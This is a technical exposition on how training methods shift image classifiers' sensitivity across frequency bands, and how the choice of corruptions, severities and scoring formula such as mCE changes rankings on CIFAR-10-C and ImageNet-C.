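In the four-by-four picture from the earlier sections, each row is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5. For the wave with one cycle across, each row of $U$ is 0.354, 0, −0.354, 0. With $v=0.2$, the picture's rows become 0.97, 0.5, 0.23, 0.5 if $r=1$ and 0.83, 0.5, 0.37, 0.5 if $r=-1$. One sign strengthens the slow wave already in the picture and the other weakens it. Choosing the sign at random keeps the map from reflecting only one of these effects.

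All the waves have the same norm, but photographs contain much more of some waves than of others. The CIFAR-10 maps use $v=4$, which gives the wave an amplitude of about 0.18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 if the norm applies to each colour channel. If the pixels of the idealised photograph from the previous section have a standard deviation of 0.25, the added wave is about 1.6 times as strong as the photograph's own one-cycle wave, but about 13 times as strong as its eight-cycle wave. A heat map therefore shows how sensitive the model is to a wave of fixed size, which does not directly measure how much the model relies on that frequency to classify clean images.

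### Heat maps of four training methods

On CIFAR-10, the naturally trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrank the low-error area in the middle of the map. Yin and colleagues based these maps on 1,000 test images.

The ImageNet maps use the whole validation set and perturbations with a norm of 15.7, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 per pixel. Natural training and Gaussian augmentation differed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest low-error area around the centre, so it was relatively robust at low and middle frequencies. At some frequencies, however, it made more errors than natural training.

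Certain single waves with a norm of 24 reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

### Noise confined to one band

A single wave is unlike most real corruptions, so Yin and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 models with noise that covered a band of frequencies. They passed Gaussian noise through a low-pass or high-pass filter, rescaled the result to a norm of 8 and added it to the test images. Without the rescaling, wider bands would do more harm simply because they contain more noise.

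The narrowest low-pass filter, with a bandwidth of 3, kept only the average brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. On noise filtered this way, the naturally trained model had less than half the error rate of the models trained with Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training. On high-frequency noise, it did far worse than both.

The low-frequency advantage of natural training is therefore clearest in a narrow band of nine of the 1,024 coefficients. Fog and contrast changes have their largest amplitudes near this band, so a weakness in this small part of the spectrum can affect benchmark results.

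### Why training with noise shifts reliance to low frequencies

Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, so it hides a photograph's fine detail before its gradual shading. Ignoring clipping, the strongest noise that Yin and colleagues used in training on ImageNet has more power than the idealised photograph at every frequency above about 24 cycles, on a grid that reaches 112. Fine detail then becomes an unreliable guide to the label, while low frequencies remain usable. Yin and colleagues hypothesise that the model learns to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, and therefore does worse when fog or a loss of contrast changes the low ones.

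A simplified classifier with two cues, one slow and one fine, shows how this can happen. Suppose each cue averages $+m$ in one category and $-m$ in the other, with standard deviation $s$, and varies independently of the other cue. If the cues follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier gives each one the weight

$$w=\frac{m}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

up to a common factor, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training noise in each cue. Let the slow cue have $m=1$ and $s=1$, and the fine cue $m=0.1$ and $s=0.1$. On clean images the two are equally informative. The table compares training without noise and with $\sigma=0.3$. The average score is the sum of $w\times m$ over both cues, and a corruption that lowers the score by more than this reverses the typical decision.

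| Training | Weight of slow cue | Weight of fine cue | Average score | Score lost if slow cue shifts by 1.5 | Score lost if fine cue shifts by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Images with noise | 0.92 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.38 | 0.3 |

The classifier trained on clean images withstands the slow shift but not the fine one, and the classifier trained with noise does the reverse. Noise training hardly changes the weight of the slow cue, but it makes the fine cue contribute much less to the score, so the fine cue can no longer make up for damage to the slow one.

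Without noise, each cue in this example contributes half of the score, so the classifier relies on them equally, but it is ten times as sensitive to a change of a given size in the fine cue. The same difference between reliance and sensitivity may explain the heat map of a naturally trained model.

Adversarial training can produce a similar shift in a different way. The search for a damaging perturbation tends to find changes that move the score a lot for their size. In the example, these are changes to the fine cue, so training on the perturbed images reduces that cue's weight.

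Yin and colleagues examined the perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in small steps to increase the model's error. Perturbations against the naturally trained model were spread evenly over the spectrum, which makes them high-frequency relative to photographs, while those against the adversarially trained model were concentrated at low frequencies. Removing fine detail, for example with JPEG compression, is a poor defence for a naturally trained model because the model is fragile at nearly all frequencies and an attacker can use lower ones.

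### Filters in front of the model

If relying on low frequencies causes the trade-off, a model forced to rely on them should show the trade-off even when trained without noise. Yin and colleagues tested this with fixed filters, called "front ends", that process each image before it reaches the network. Their low-pass front end keeps waves with up to 7 cycles in each direction on CIFAR-10 and up to 22 on ImageNet.

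The high-pass front end is much milder than its name suggests. With bandwidths of 31 on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, it removes only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or down the picture. In the idealised 32-pixel photograph, those waves have about 30% of the energy above zero frequency.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities for each corruption.

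| Test images | CIFAR-10: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 92 | 94 | 76 | 71 | 75 |
| Fog | 90 | 82 | 88 | 57 | 40 | 65 |
| Contrast | 82 | 69 | 78 | 44 | 35 | 49 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 74 | 54 | 43 | 49 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 91 | 75 | 50 | 58 | 44 |

As expected, the low-pass front end raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast on both datasets. The high-pass front end lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 corruption, but more on noise and blur than on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy on fog and contrast, so the general remark by Yin and colleagues that it degrades performance on all corruptions holds only for CIFAR-10.

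This is stronger evidence of a cause than the heat maps, because the filter is the only deliberate difference between the models. However, the filter both limits what the model can learn from and removes part of the corruption at test time. For example, the low-pass front end on ImageNet blocks about 96% of the energy of flat noise.

Even so, it raised shot-noise accuracy by only six points, to 49%, while Gaussian augmentation reached 68%. A likely reason is that the noise within the remaining band is as strong as before, and the model was not trained on it. Gaussian augmentation apparently teaches a model to handle noise in the frequencies it still uses, as well as to ignore the highest ones.

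### Changing a model's gradients directly

Another way to test the explanation is to change a model's sensitivities without filtering its images. The input gradient describes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's loss, the quantity training is meant to reduce. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the loss's sensitivity to each wave. They computed the share of the gradient's power at each frequency and averaged it over 1,000 images. Unlike a heat map, this measures the response to very small changes, so it may not show what happens when a large wave is added.

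Naturally trained models were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet and to low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Such models therefore do not always have a high-frequency bias, even if "bias" refers only to sensitivity. Adversarial training moved the peak sensitivity to low frequencies, and Gaussian augmentation shifted sensitivity slightly in the same direction.

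Krishnamachari and colleagues then added a penalty during training that made models less sensitive outside a chosen band. They tested these models on corruptions at severity 2, using 25 ImageNet categories. The model that they pushed towards low frequencies did not lose accuracy on fog or contrast:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
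| Gaussian augmentation | 84.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The small gains may be due to chance. Doubling the strength of a similar penalty that favours middle frequencies lowered fog accuracy from 53.1% to 39.6%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence here. The 31-point loss from adversarial training is less likely to be due to chance.

These results suggest that low-frequency sensitivity alone does not make a model fragile to fog. The "low" band in this experiment reaches about 37 cycles, far above the few cycles where fog is strongest, so the model could still have used a wide range of frequencies. Adversarial training may leave a model with fewer usable cues. Measuring how the gradient's power is divided across frequencies would not reveal this.

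Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, also modified input gradients, and they pushed them in both directions. For a one-dimensional spectrum with amplitudes $M_1,\dots,M_l$ from the lowest frequency to the highest, they define the low-frequency bias of a gradient as

$$B_{\text{low}}=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. Larger amplitudes in the lower half of the spectrum raise $B_{\text{low}}$, and larger amplitudes in the upper half reduce it. For images, they sum this measure over the rows and columns of the gradient's spectrum. Training can then reward a high value or, with the sign reversed, a low one.

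They combined this with a fast form of adversarial training that computes each perturbation in one step. The table shows the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption | Gradients pushed to high frequencies | Fast adversarial training alone | Gradients pushed to low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Contrast | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% |
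| Impulse noise | 57.7% | 64.5% | 71.6% |

The trade-off appears in both directions. The reported standard deviations in the first two columns are about 3 to 9 points, so differences between neighbouring columns are uncertain, but differences between the outer columns are mostly larger.

The last column shows that fast adversarial training on its own had only 0.01% accuracy against PGD, while the version with low-frequency gradients reached 46%. So the low-frequency gradients may have changed corruption accuracy partly by making the adversarial training work.

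The results for natural training don't have this problem, and the effect there was smaller. Favouring low-frequency gradients raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3%, reduced it on contrast from 75.1% to 73.5% and made no clear difference on fog. Clean accuracy stayed at 93.1%. Chan and colleagues found that stronger versions of the penalty concentrated the gradients further at low frequencies but performed worse overall. A moderate shift can therefore improve accuracy on noise with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

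### Smoother features and a pair of experts

Saikia and colleagues made a model less sensitive to fine changes by smoothing its early features. The first layer of a convolutional network turns the image into a set of feature maps, each showing where the image contains a certain small pattern. If $h_{p,q}$ is the value in row $p$ and column $q$ of a feature map $h$, the map's total variation is

$$\mathrm{TV}(h)=\sum_{p,q}\Bigl(\bigl|h_{p+1,q}-h_{p,q}\bigr|+\bigl|h_{p,q+1}-h_{p,q}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

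Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. Noise increases these differences, so a penalty on total variation favours filters that respond less to noise. The penalty applies only during training and leaves the test images unchanged, whereas denoising each test image would be slow and could remove useful detail.

Saikia and colleagues tested this on a 100-category version of ImageNet and report mCE as the plain average error. Adding the penalty to AugMix cut mCE from 40.9% to 35.9% but increased the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. Errors fell on the high-frequency corruptions and rose on brightness, contrast and fog. This resembles the trade-off of Gaussian augmentation, although the model was trained without added noise.

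They then tried to avoid the trade-off by averaging two models' predictions. They trained the high-frequency expert, which is robust to high-frequency corruptions, with the total-variation penalty and additional training on Gaussian noise and blur. They gave the low-frequency expert additional training on contrast changes. Contrast training also helped on fog, frost and brightness, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that training on low-frequency noise reduced accuracy on fog.

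The table compares the experts with ordinary models and pairs, all trained with AugMix.

| Model or pair | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| High-frequency expert alone | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Low-frequency expert alone | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| Two ordinary models | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Two models, each also trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Two experts without the total-variation penalty | 11.4% | 28.4% |
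| Two experts | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Averaging the two experts recovered most of the clean-image accuracy that the high-frequency expert had lost. The pair had an mCE 13.2 points lower than two ordinary models, but the experts had also trained on extra corruptions. Compared with two models trained on all the same corruptions, the gain was 3.1 points, or only 0.6 without the total-variation penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training images, and specialisation by itself added little. Saikia and colleagues did not report a pair in which both models had the penalty and all the extra training, so the separate contribution of specialisation remains uncertain.

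On the full ImageNet benchmark, mCE is measured relative to AlexNet. Training there also used DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. Two ordinary models had an mCE of 51.9 and a clean error of 24.0%, while the pair of experts had an mCE of 47.9 and a clean error of 22.7%.

The experts had trained on Gaussian noise and contrast changes, two of the benchmark's 15 main corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to use in training. A version that used the total-variation penalty in one model, without this extra training, scored 49.7, with a clean error of 23.6%. This improvement is smaller, but it is a fairer measure of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

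### Newer models and frequency tests

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, studied what an image classifier could learn from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. They used distillation, training an ordinary image model partly to imitate the predictions of a model that had learned from event-camera data. They then compared several training methods on the same network, ResNet-34, by adding noise in narrow frequency bands to ImageNet pictures. The table gives the results for noise centred at 95% of the highest frequency along either axis.

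| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with high-frequency noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 44.3% | 29.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 58.2% | 16.2 |
| Event-camera distillation | 69.7% | 57.5% | 12.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 64.5% | 1.5 |

Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise again protected models at high frequencies, with adversarial training the most robust by far. The event-distilled model also lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one, but its advantage shrank at frequencies below half of the maximum. The difference in accuracy loss also fell from 17.4 points to 4.2 when both models were trained with a stronger recipe.

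High-frequency robustness in this test did not carry over to the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, on which the event-distilled model did about as well as the ordinary model or worse. Such noise has most of its energy at high frequencies, but Kihara and colleagues attribute the result to its flat spectrum, which means it also disturbs the low and middle frequencies that the model uses to find edges.

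The measured accuracy losses also depend heavily on the test's settings. Kihara and colleagues report that using a circular band instead of a square one and halving the noise made the losses about a hundred times smaller. Yin and colleagues rescaled the noise after filtering, but Kihara and colleagues' formula does not, so the noise is stronger in some bands than in others. The band centred at 95% of the maximum frequency passes about 19% of the original noise energy, while an equally wide band centred at 15% passes about 3%. Comparing models within one band is still sound, but a larger loss at high frequencies does not by itself show greater sensitivity there.

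Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that one was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the spectra of adversarial perturbations on ImageNet and found that an ordinary vision transformer was more sensitive to middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one.

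Newer training methods can weaken the trade-off. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. Adding Gaussian noise to only one square patch of each training image raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7% on a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, and accuracy on fog and contrast by about two points each. A plausible reason is that the rest of the image keeps its fine detail, so high frequencies remain useful during training. Accuracy still fell slightly on some corruptions, including by 1.1 points on defocus blur.

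Zhang and colleagues combined these noisy patches with a schedule that uses low-resolution images for the first three quarters of training. In their Fourier heat map, based on 500 images, this method produced fewer errors than the standard method over much of the spectrum, especially at low to middle frequencies, but more errors in a range between the middle and high frequencies. Like AutoAugment, it improved average robustness but increased vulnerability at some frequencies.

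The difference between bands may be much smaller in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) added low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise to images and found that each type changed about half of the answers. This figure is not comparable with the error rates in a Fourier heat map, because a changed answer is not necessarily wrong. It does indicate that these models can be unstable even when only low frequencies change.

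## How the mix of corruptions and the scoring formula decide a ranking

A training method that protects a model at some frequencies and exposes it at others has no single level of robustness. Its rank depends on how much each band counts towards the score. In mean corruption accuracy, the plain average over all corruptions and severities, a band counts in proportion to the number of corruption types in it. Suppose a benchmark has $K$ types, of which $K_b$ belong to band $b$, and let $A_b(m)$ be the average accuracy of model $m$ on those types. Then

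$$\text{mean corruption accuracy}=\sum_b w_b\,A_b(m),\qquad w_b=\frac{K_b}{K}$$

The weights $w_b$ are the benchmark's spectral profile, meaning how its corruptions are spread over the bands. The gap between two models is the weighted sum of their gaps in each band:

$$\sum_b w_b\,\bigl[A_b(m)-A_b(m')\bigr]$$

If $m$ is more accurate than $m'$ in every band, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. If each model is more accurate in at least one band, either can rank higher, depending on the weights.

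### Counting the corruptions in each band

The spectral profile of CIFAR-10-C depends on who does the sorting. The table counts its 15 main types in three ways.

| Sorting | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Two bands, with noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression all high | 9 | – | 5 |

The last row leaves out elastic transformation, which has no clear frequency band. If it counts as high, two thirds of the benchmark is high-frequency. Sun and colleagues and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues classify only pixelation and JPEG compression differently, because they compared different spectra. CIFAR-10-C can therefore look perfectly balanced or heavily skewed towards high frequencies, depending on how its corruptions are classified.

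Sorting the 15 corruption types into different frequency bands changes the description of the benchmark but not the score, which averages over all of them. The score isn't neutral even when each band has the same number of corruptions. A method that gains 20 points in one band and loses 10 in another comes out ahead if the two bands have equal weight, and the size of those gains and losses depends on how strong the designers made each corruption.

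### A ranking that changes with the mix

Yin and colleagues' results on their version of CIFAR-10-C show how much the weights matter. In Sun and colleagues' sorting, that version has five high-frequency types (impulse, shot and speckle noise, pixelation and JPEG compression), six mid-frequency types (five blurs and elastic transformation) and four low-frequency types (brightness, contrast, fog and snow). The band averages in the table are calculated from the accuracies that Yin and colleagues published for each corruption. Neither the grouping nor the averages are their own.

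| Training | High | Mid | Low | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 69.1% | 76.9% | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 89.5% | 81.1% | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 80.8% | 81.8% | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| Low-pass front end | 77.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| AutoAugment | 79.5% | 86.5% | 93.9% | 86.1% |

Gaussian augmentation, which makes a model rely less on fine detail, beats natural training by 20.4 points in the high band and 4.2 in the middle, and loses by 10.6 in the low band. With 5 high, 6 mid and 4 low types, the gains outweigh the loss and it leads by 5.6 points overall. Now suppose that the designers had chosen 2 high, 6 mid and 7 low types, and that any new corruptions behave like the average of their group. The two scores become

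$$\text{natural: }\frac{2(69.1)+6(76.9)+7(88.1)}{15}=81.1,\qquad\text{Gaussian: }\frac{2(89.5)+6(81.1)+7(77.4)}{15}=80.5$$

and natural training leads. The same can be done for all five models:

| Training | 5 high, 6 mid, 4 low | 2 high, 6 mid, 7 low | 7 high, 6 mid, 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 77.3% | 81.1% | 74.8% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 82.9% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.1% |
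| Low-pass front end | 83.0% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| AutoAugment | 86.1% | 89.0% | 84.2% |

Gaussian augmentation ranks last of the five in the second column and first in the third. Some of the gaps are well under a point, so the exact order in each column is not very meaningful. The change in Gaussian augmentation's lead over natural training is much larger, from almost 10 points to slightly below zero.

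Some rankings stay the same whatever the mix of corruptions. AutoAugment is more accurate than natural training in all three bands, so it ranks higher however the bands are weighted.

That new corruptions will behave like their group is a strong assumption, because results vary widely among the low-frequency corruptions. Gaussian augmentation lost 25 points on contrast and 18 on fog, but only 2.5 on brightness, and it gained 3 on snow. The ranking therefore depends on which low-frequency types are added, as well as how many. If the three added types all behaved like fog, natural training would lead by 81.4% to 79.4%, but if they all behaved like snow, Gaussian augmentation would stay ahead by 82.7% to 80.5%.

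The ranking also reverses on a subset of the benchmark's own corruptions. Without the five high-frequency types, natural training averages 81.4% over the remaining ten and Gaussian augmentation averages 79.6%.

Models with nearly equal average scores can also perform very differently across frequency bands. The low-pass front end, a fixed filter that removes fine detail before the image reaches the network, averages 83.0%, against 82.9% for Gaussian augmentation. It is 12.5 points worse in the high band, 7.6 points better in the middle band and 4.5 points better in the low band. Replacing one typical high-frequency corruption type with a typical mid-frequency one would put it 1.4 points ahead, and the opposite swap would put Gaussian augmentation 1.3 points ahead. Gaussian augmentation is the better choice for noisy images and the low-pass front end is better for blurry ones, but the averages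 don't show this difference.

### Sorting corruptions by how models respond

The band counts rest on spectra, but there is a more direct way to find out whether a benchmark counts the same weakness several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far training on one corruption helps with another. They trained one model on corruption $a$, one on corruption $b$ and a standard one on clean images only. Let $R_b^{a}$ be the accuracy of the model trained on $a$ when tested on $b$, divided by its accuracy on clean images, and let the superscript 0 mark the standard model. The overlapping score is

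$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_b^{a}-R_b^{0}}{R_b^{b}-R_b^{0}}+\frac{R_a^{b}-R_a^{0}}{R_a^{a}-R_a^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. If training on noise raises the relative accuracy on blur from 0.5 to 0.6, and training on blur raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the first fraction is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The score is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same and 0 when neither helps with the other.

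On a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably, and the pattern was very similar for two different network designs. Laugros and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is unbalanced, because a method that helps with one of these corruptions gets credit for several. They then split the benchmark into the eight types that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives the mean corruption error for each part, relative to AlexNet. Lower is better.

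| Training | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| Stylized images added | 71 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| Adversarial noise (ANT) | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

The mix of standard corruptions decides the ranking of two published methods, ANT and AugMix. ANT trains a classifier on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. It beats AugMix on the first group and loses to it on the second. When the groups are weighted by size, ANT scores about 64 and AugMix about 66 over the whole benchmark. AugMix would lead if the overlapping types made up less than a third of the list instead of eight fifteenths.

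All four methods improved more on the overlapping group. Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the imbalance, since researchers developed several of these methods using ImageNet-C to measure progress. That may be part of the reason, but the standard model also had more room to improve on the overlapping group, where its error was 81, compared with 73 on the other group. The split is therefore clearer evidence that the weights matter than of why the methods improved unevenly.

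In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici grouped 40 corruptions into six categories by the similarity of their overlapping scores. Across 21 models, accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions shared a category and 0.10 if they did not. They then drew thousands of random benchmarks. Among those with six corruptions, scores were better predictors of accuracy losses on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, when the corruptions came from more categories. The average correlation was 0.70 with two categories, 0.73 with three and 0.76 with six. This supports spreading corruptions over more categories, although the improvement is modest.

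### How the mCE reweights the bands

The mean corruption error (mCE) adds a second set of weights, which the formula does not make obvious. Let $\bar E_k(m_0)$ be the baseline model's error on corruption $k$, averaged over the severities. Because the mCE divides by this number, it ranks models in the same order as a weighted average of their errors, with weights

$$v_k=\frac{1/\bar E_k(m_0)}{\sum_j 1/\bar E_j(m_0)}$$

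Each percentage point of error on a corruption counts more when the baseline makes fewer errors on it. Yin and colleagues' baseline, the naturally trained model, had an error of 5.1% on brightness and 45.7% on impulse noise, so one point of brightness error counts about nine times as much as one point of impulse-noise error.

This explains how adversarial training could raise average accuracy and still worsen the mCE. On impulse noise, it cut the error by 14.5 points, which lowered the mCE by about 2. On brightness, it raised the error by only 7.9 points, to 13.0%, but this was 2.55 times the baseline's error and added about 10 to the mCE. Fog, where the ratio to the baseline's error was 2.73, added about 12. The ratio averaged 0.84 over the other 13 corruptions, so without brightness and fog the mCE would have favoured adversarial training.

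Adding up the weights within each band shows how far the two scores differ. The first two rows use Yin and colleagues' version of the corruptions, and the last two use the standard 15.

| Score | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Yin and colleagues' types | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| mCE with their natural baseline | 19.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Plain average, standard types | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
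| mCE with AlexNet on ImageNet-C | 32.8% | 33.5% | 33.6% |

With the natural baseline, the mCE behaves roughly like a plain average over 3 high-frequency, 5 mid-frequency and 7 low-frequency corruption types. Brightness alone has 22% of the weight. The low-pass front end and Gaussian augmentation tied on average accuracy, but their mCE scores are 89 and 98, respectively.

Both scores are valid, but the plain average counts every additional error equally, while the mCE measures change relative to the baseline. An engineer whose system already handles brightness changes well might reasonably care that adversarial training makes errors on them two and a half times as common. But the mCE's weighting of corruptions depends only on how well the baseline handles each one.

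Using AlexNet as the reference model weights the corruptions much more evenly, because AlexNet does poorly on all of them. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on each ImageNet-C corruption, and the weights these errors give differ by a factor of at most 1.6. When the corruptions are sorted into three frequency bands as Sun and colleagues do, each band keeps almost exactly a third of the weight.

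Measuring errors relative to a naturally trained baseline does not always reverse a ranking. On the 12 ImageNet corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested, their natural model's error rates ranged only from 30% to 63%. Gaussian augmentation raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 57.4% and gave an mCE of 89 against that baseline, calculated from the published accuracies, so both scores favor the augmented model. Large distortions arise when the baseline is almost perfect on some corruptions and poor on others, as it was on CIFAR-10.

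Averaging ratios also makes the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Adversarial training has an mCE of 108 when natural training is the baseline, and natural training has an mCE of 120 when adversarial training is the baseline, so whichever model is not the baseline looks worse. A geometric mean, which multiplies the 15 ratios and takes the fifteenth root, would remove this contradiction, because changing the baseline would multiply every model's score by the same number. On these results it favours adversarial training, with a score of 93 against 100 for natural training.

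Baselines still vary between benchmarks. *uTHCD-C* (2026), which tests the recognition of handwritten Tamil characters, measures mCE against the network VGG16-BN. One of the models it tests, MnasNet, scores 1.85 (185 on the scale used above) despite more than 97% accuracy on clean images. Such a score is hard to interpret without the underlying errors, since a small number of extra mistakes can produce a large ratio if the baseline made very few.

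### Severity is another hidden weight

A corruption affects a ranking only to the extent that models differ on it. In the results above, accuracy across the five models ranged from 87% to 96% on brightness and from 57% to 95% on contrast. The plain average weights both equally, but contrast affects the order much more. If the designers had made the brightness changes harsher or the contrast changes gentler, the relative influence of the two could have changed, even with the same list of corruptions.

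The five severity levels are not equally strong across corruption types. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured how much several corruptions change an image. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared pixel change}}$$

in decibels (dB). A lower PSNR means a larger change, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared change. The table gives averages over 500 images from each dataset.

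| Corruption | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24.5 | 13.4 | 28.1 | 20.3 |
| Motion blur | 23.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| JPEG compression | 29.0 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 27.6 |
| Fog | 14.4 | 12.2 | 26.2 | 15.1 |

On ImageNet-C, the mildest fog causes about ten times as much squared pixel change as the harshest JPEG compression. Severity levels also differ between the two benchmarks, with level-1 fog about 15 times as strong on ImageNet-C as on CIFAR-10-C. The steps within one corruption type can be uneven too. Motion blur on CIFAR-10-C has the same PSNR, 22.7 dB, at severities 3 and 4, so the average may include nearly the same test twice.

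Zhang, Prasse and colleagues used these measurements to calibrate six new corruptions that imitate faulty sensors, such as dead pixels and missing lines. Before testing any model, they set the mildest level near 25 dB and the harshest near 12 to 14 dB. They left the four standard corruptions unchanged. They caution that different types of corruption at the same severity may still not be equally difficult.

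Their own results support this. At severity 5 on ImageNet, Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of three models to between 5% and 9%, while hiding large patches of the picture left it between 47% and 54%. Yet hiding the patches changed the pixels more, with a PSNR of 11.8 dB against 13.4 dB for the noise. PSNR measures the total energy of the difference image and ignores its frequency and location. A patch leaves the rest of the picture intact, while noise of similar energy affects all of it.

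*AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, found a similar problem with contrast as the measure. At severity 3, simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast to almost the same level, yet one detector found 39% of the people under one corruption and only 6% under the other. The benchmark therefore uses contrast to check that each corruption gets stronger from level to level, not to compare difficulty between corruptions.

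For vision-language models, a higher severity level may not be harder. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine such models on two datasets and found that, on both, frosted glass blur did the most harm at its lowest severity and the least at its highest. A benchmark designer can equalise the pixel change, the contrast or a chosen model's error, but equalising one generally leaves the others unequal.

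### Saved files and corruptions applied in memory

Two laboratories can get different scores with the same corruptions, severities and formula if one tests on the official ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, and the other applies the corruptions in memory.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a model trained with Gaussian augmentation on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% on the official files, which are JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Accuracy probably fell because compression made the noise correlated across pixels, whereas the noise used in training was independent at each pixel.

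Their ordinary model lost much less accuracy. Averaged over the severities, its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.6% on Gaussian noise and from 40.3% to 31.1% on defocus blur. The file format affects some training methods and corruptions more than others, so a comparison on saved files can understate the benefit of noise training. The difference is large enough that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions of a corruption as separate test sets.

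Ford and colleagues also left Gaussian noise out of their overall average because one of their models had trained on it. This is a sensible precaution, but it too changes the mix. Their scores, Yin and colleagues' scores and scores on the official files are all reported under the benchmark's name, but they come from different lists of corruptions or different images.

### A small average gain with a loss on noise

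These choices affect a more recent claim of improvement. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a network rely on the shapes of objects instead of fine texture. During training, they used a low-pass filter to make a blurred copy of the input to each of the first three layers, and added a penalty that pushed each layer to respond the same way to the original and the copy.

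On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose by 0.27 points, from 68.33% to 68.60%, while accuracy on noise fell by 1.91 points, from 51.53% to 49.62%. Accuracy on blur rose by 1.93 points, as expected for a network trained to treat blurred and sharp inputs alike. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on contrast and 1.9 on fog, but rose by 3.1 on frost. Ranabhat and colleagues suggest that the method may suppress fine detail needed to classify noisy images, but judge that its benefits outweigh this loss.

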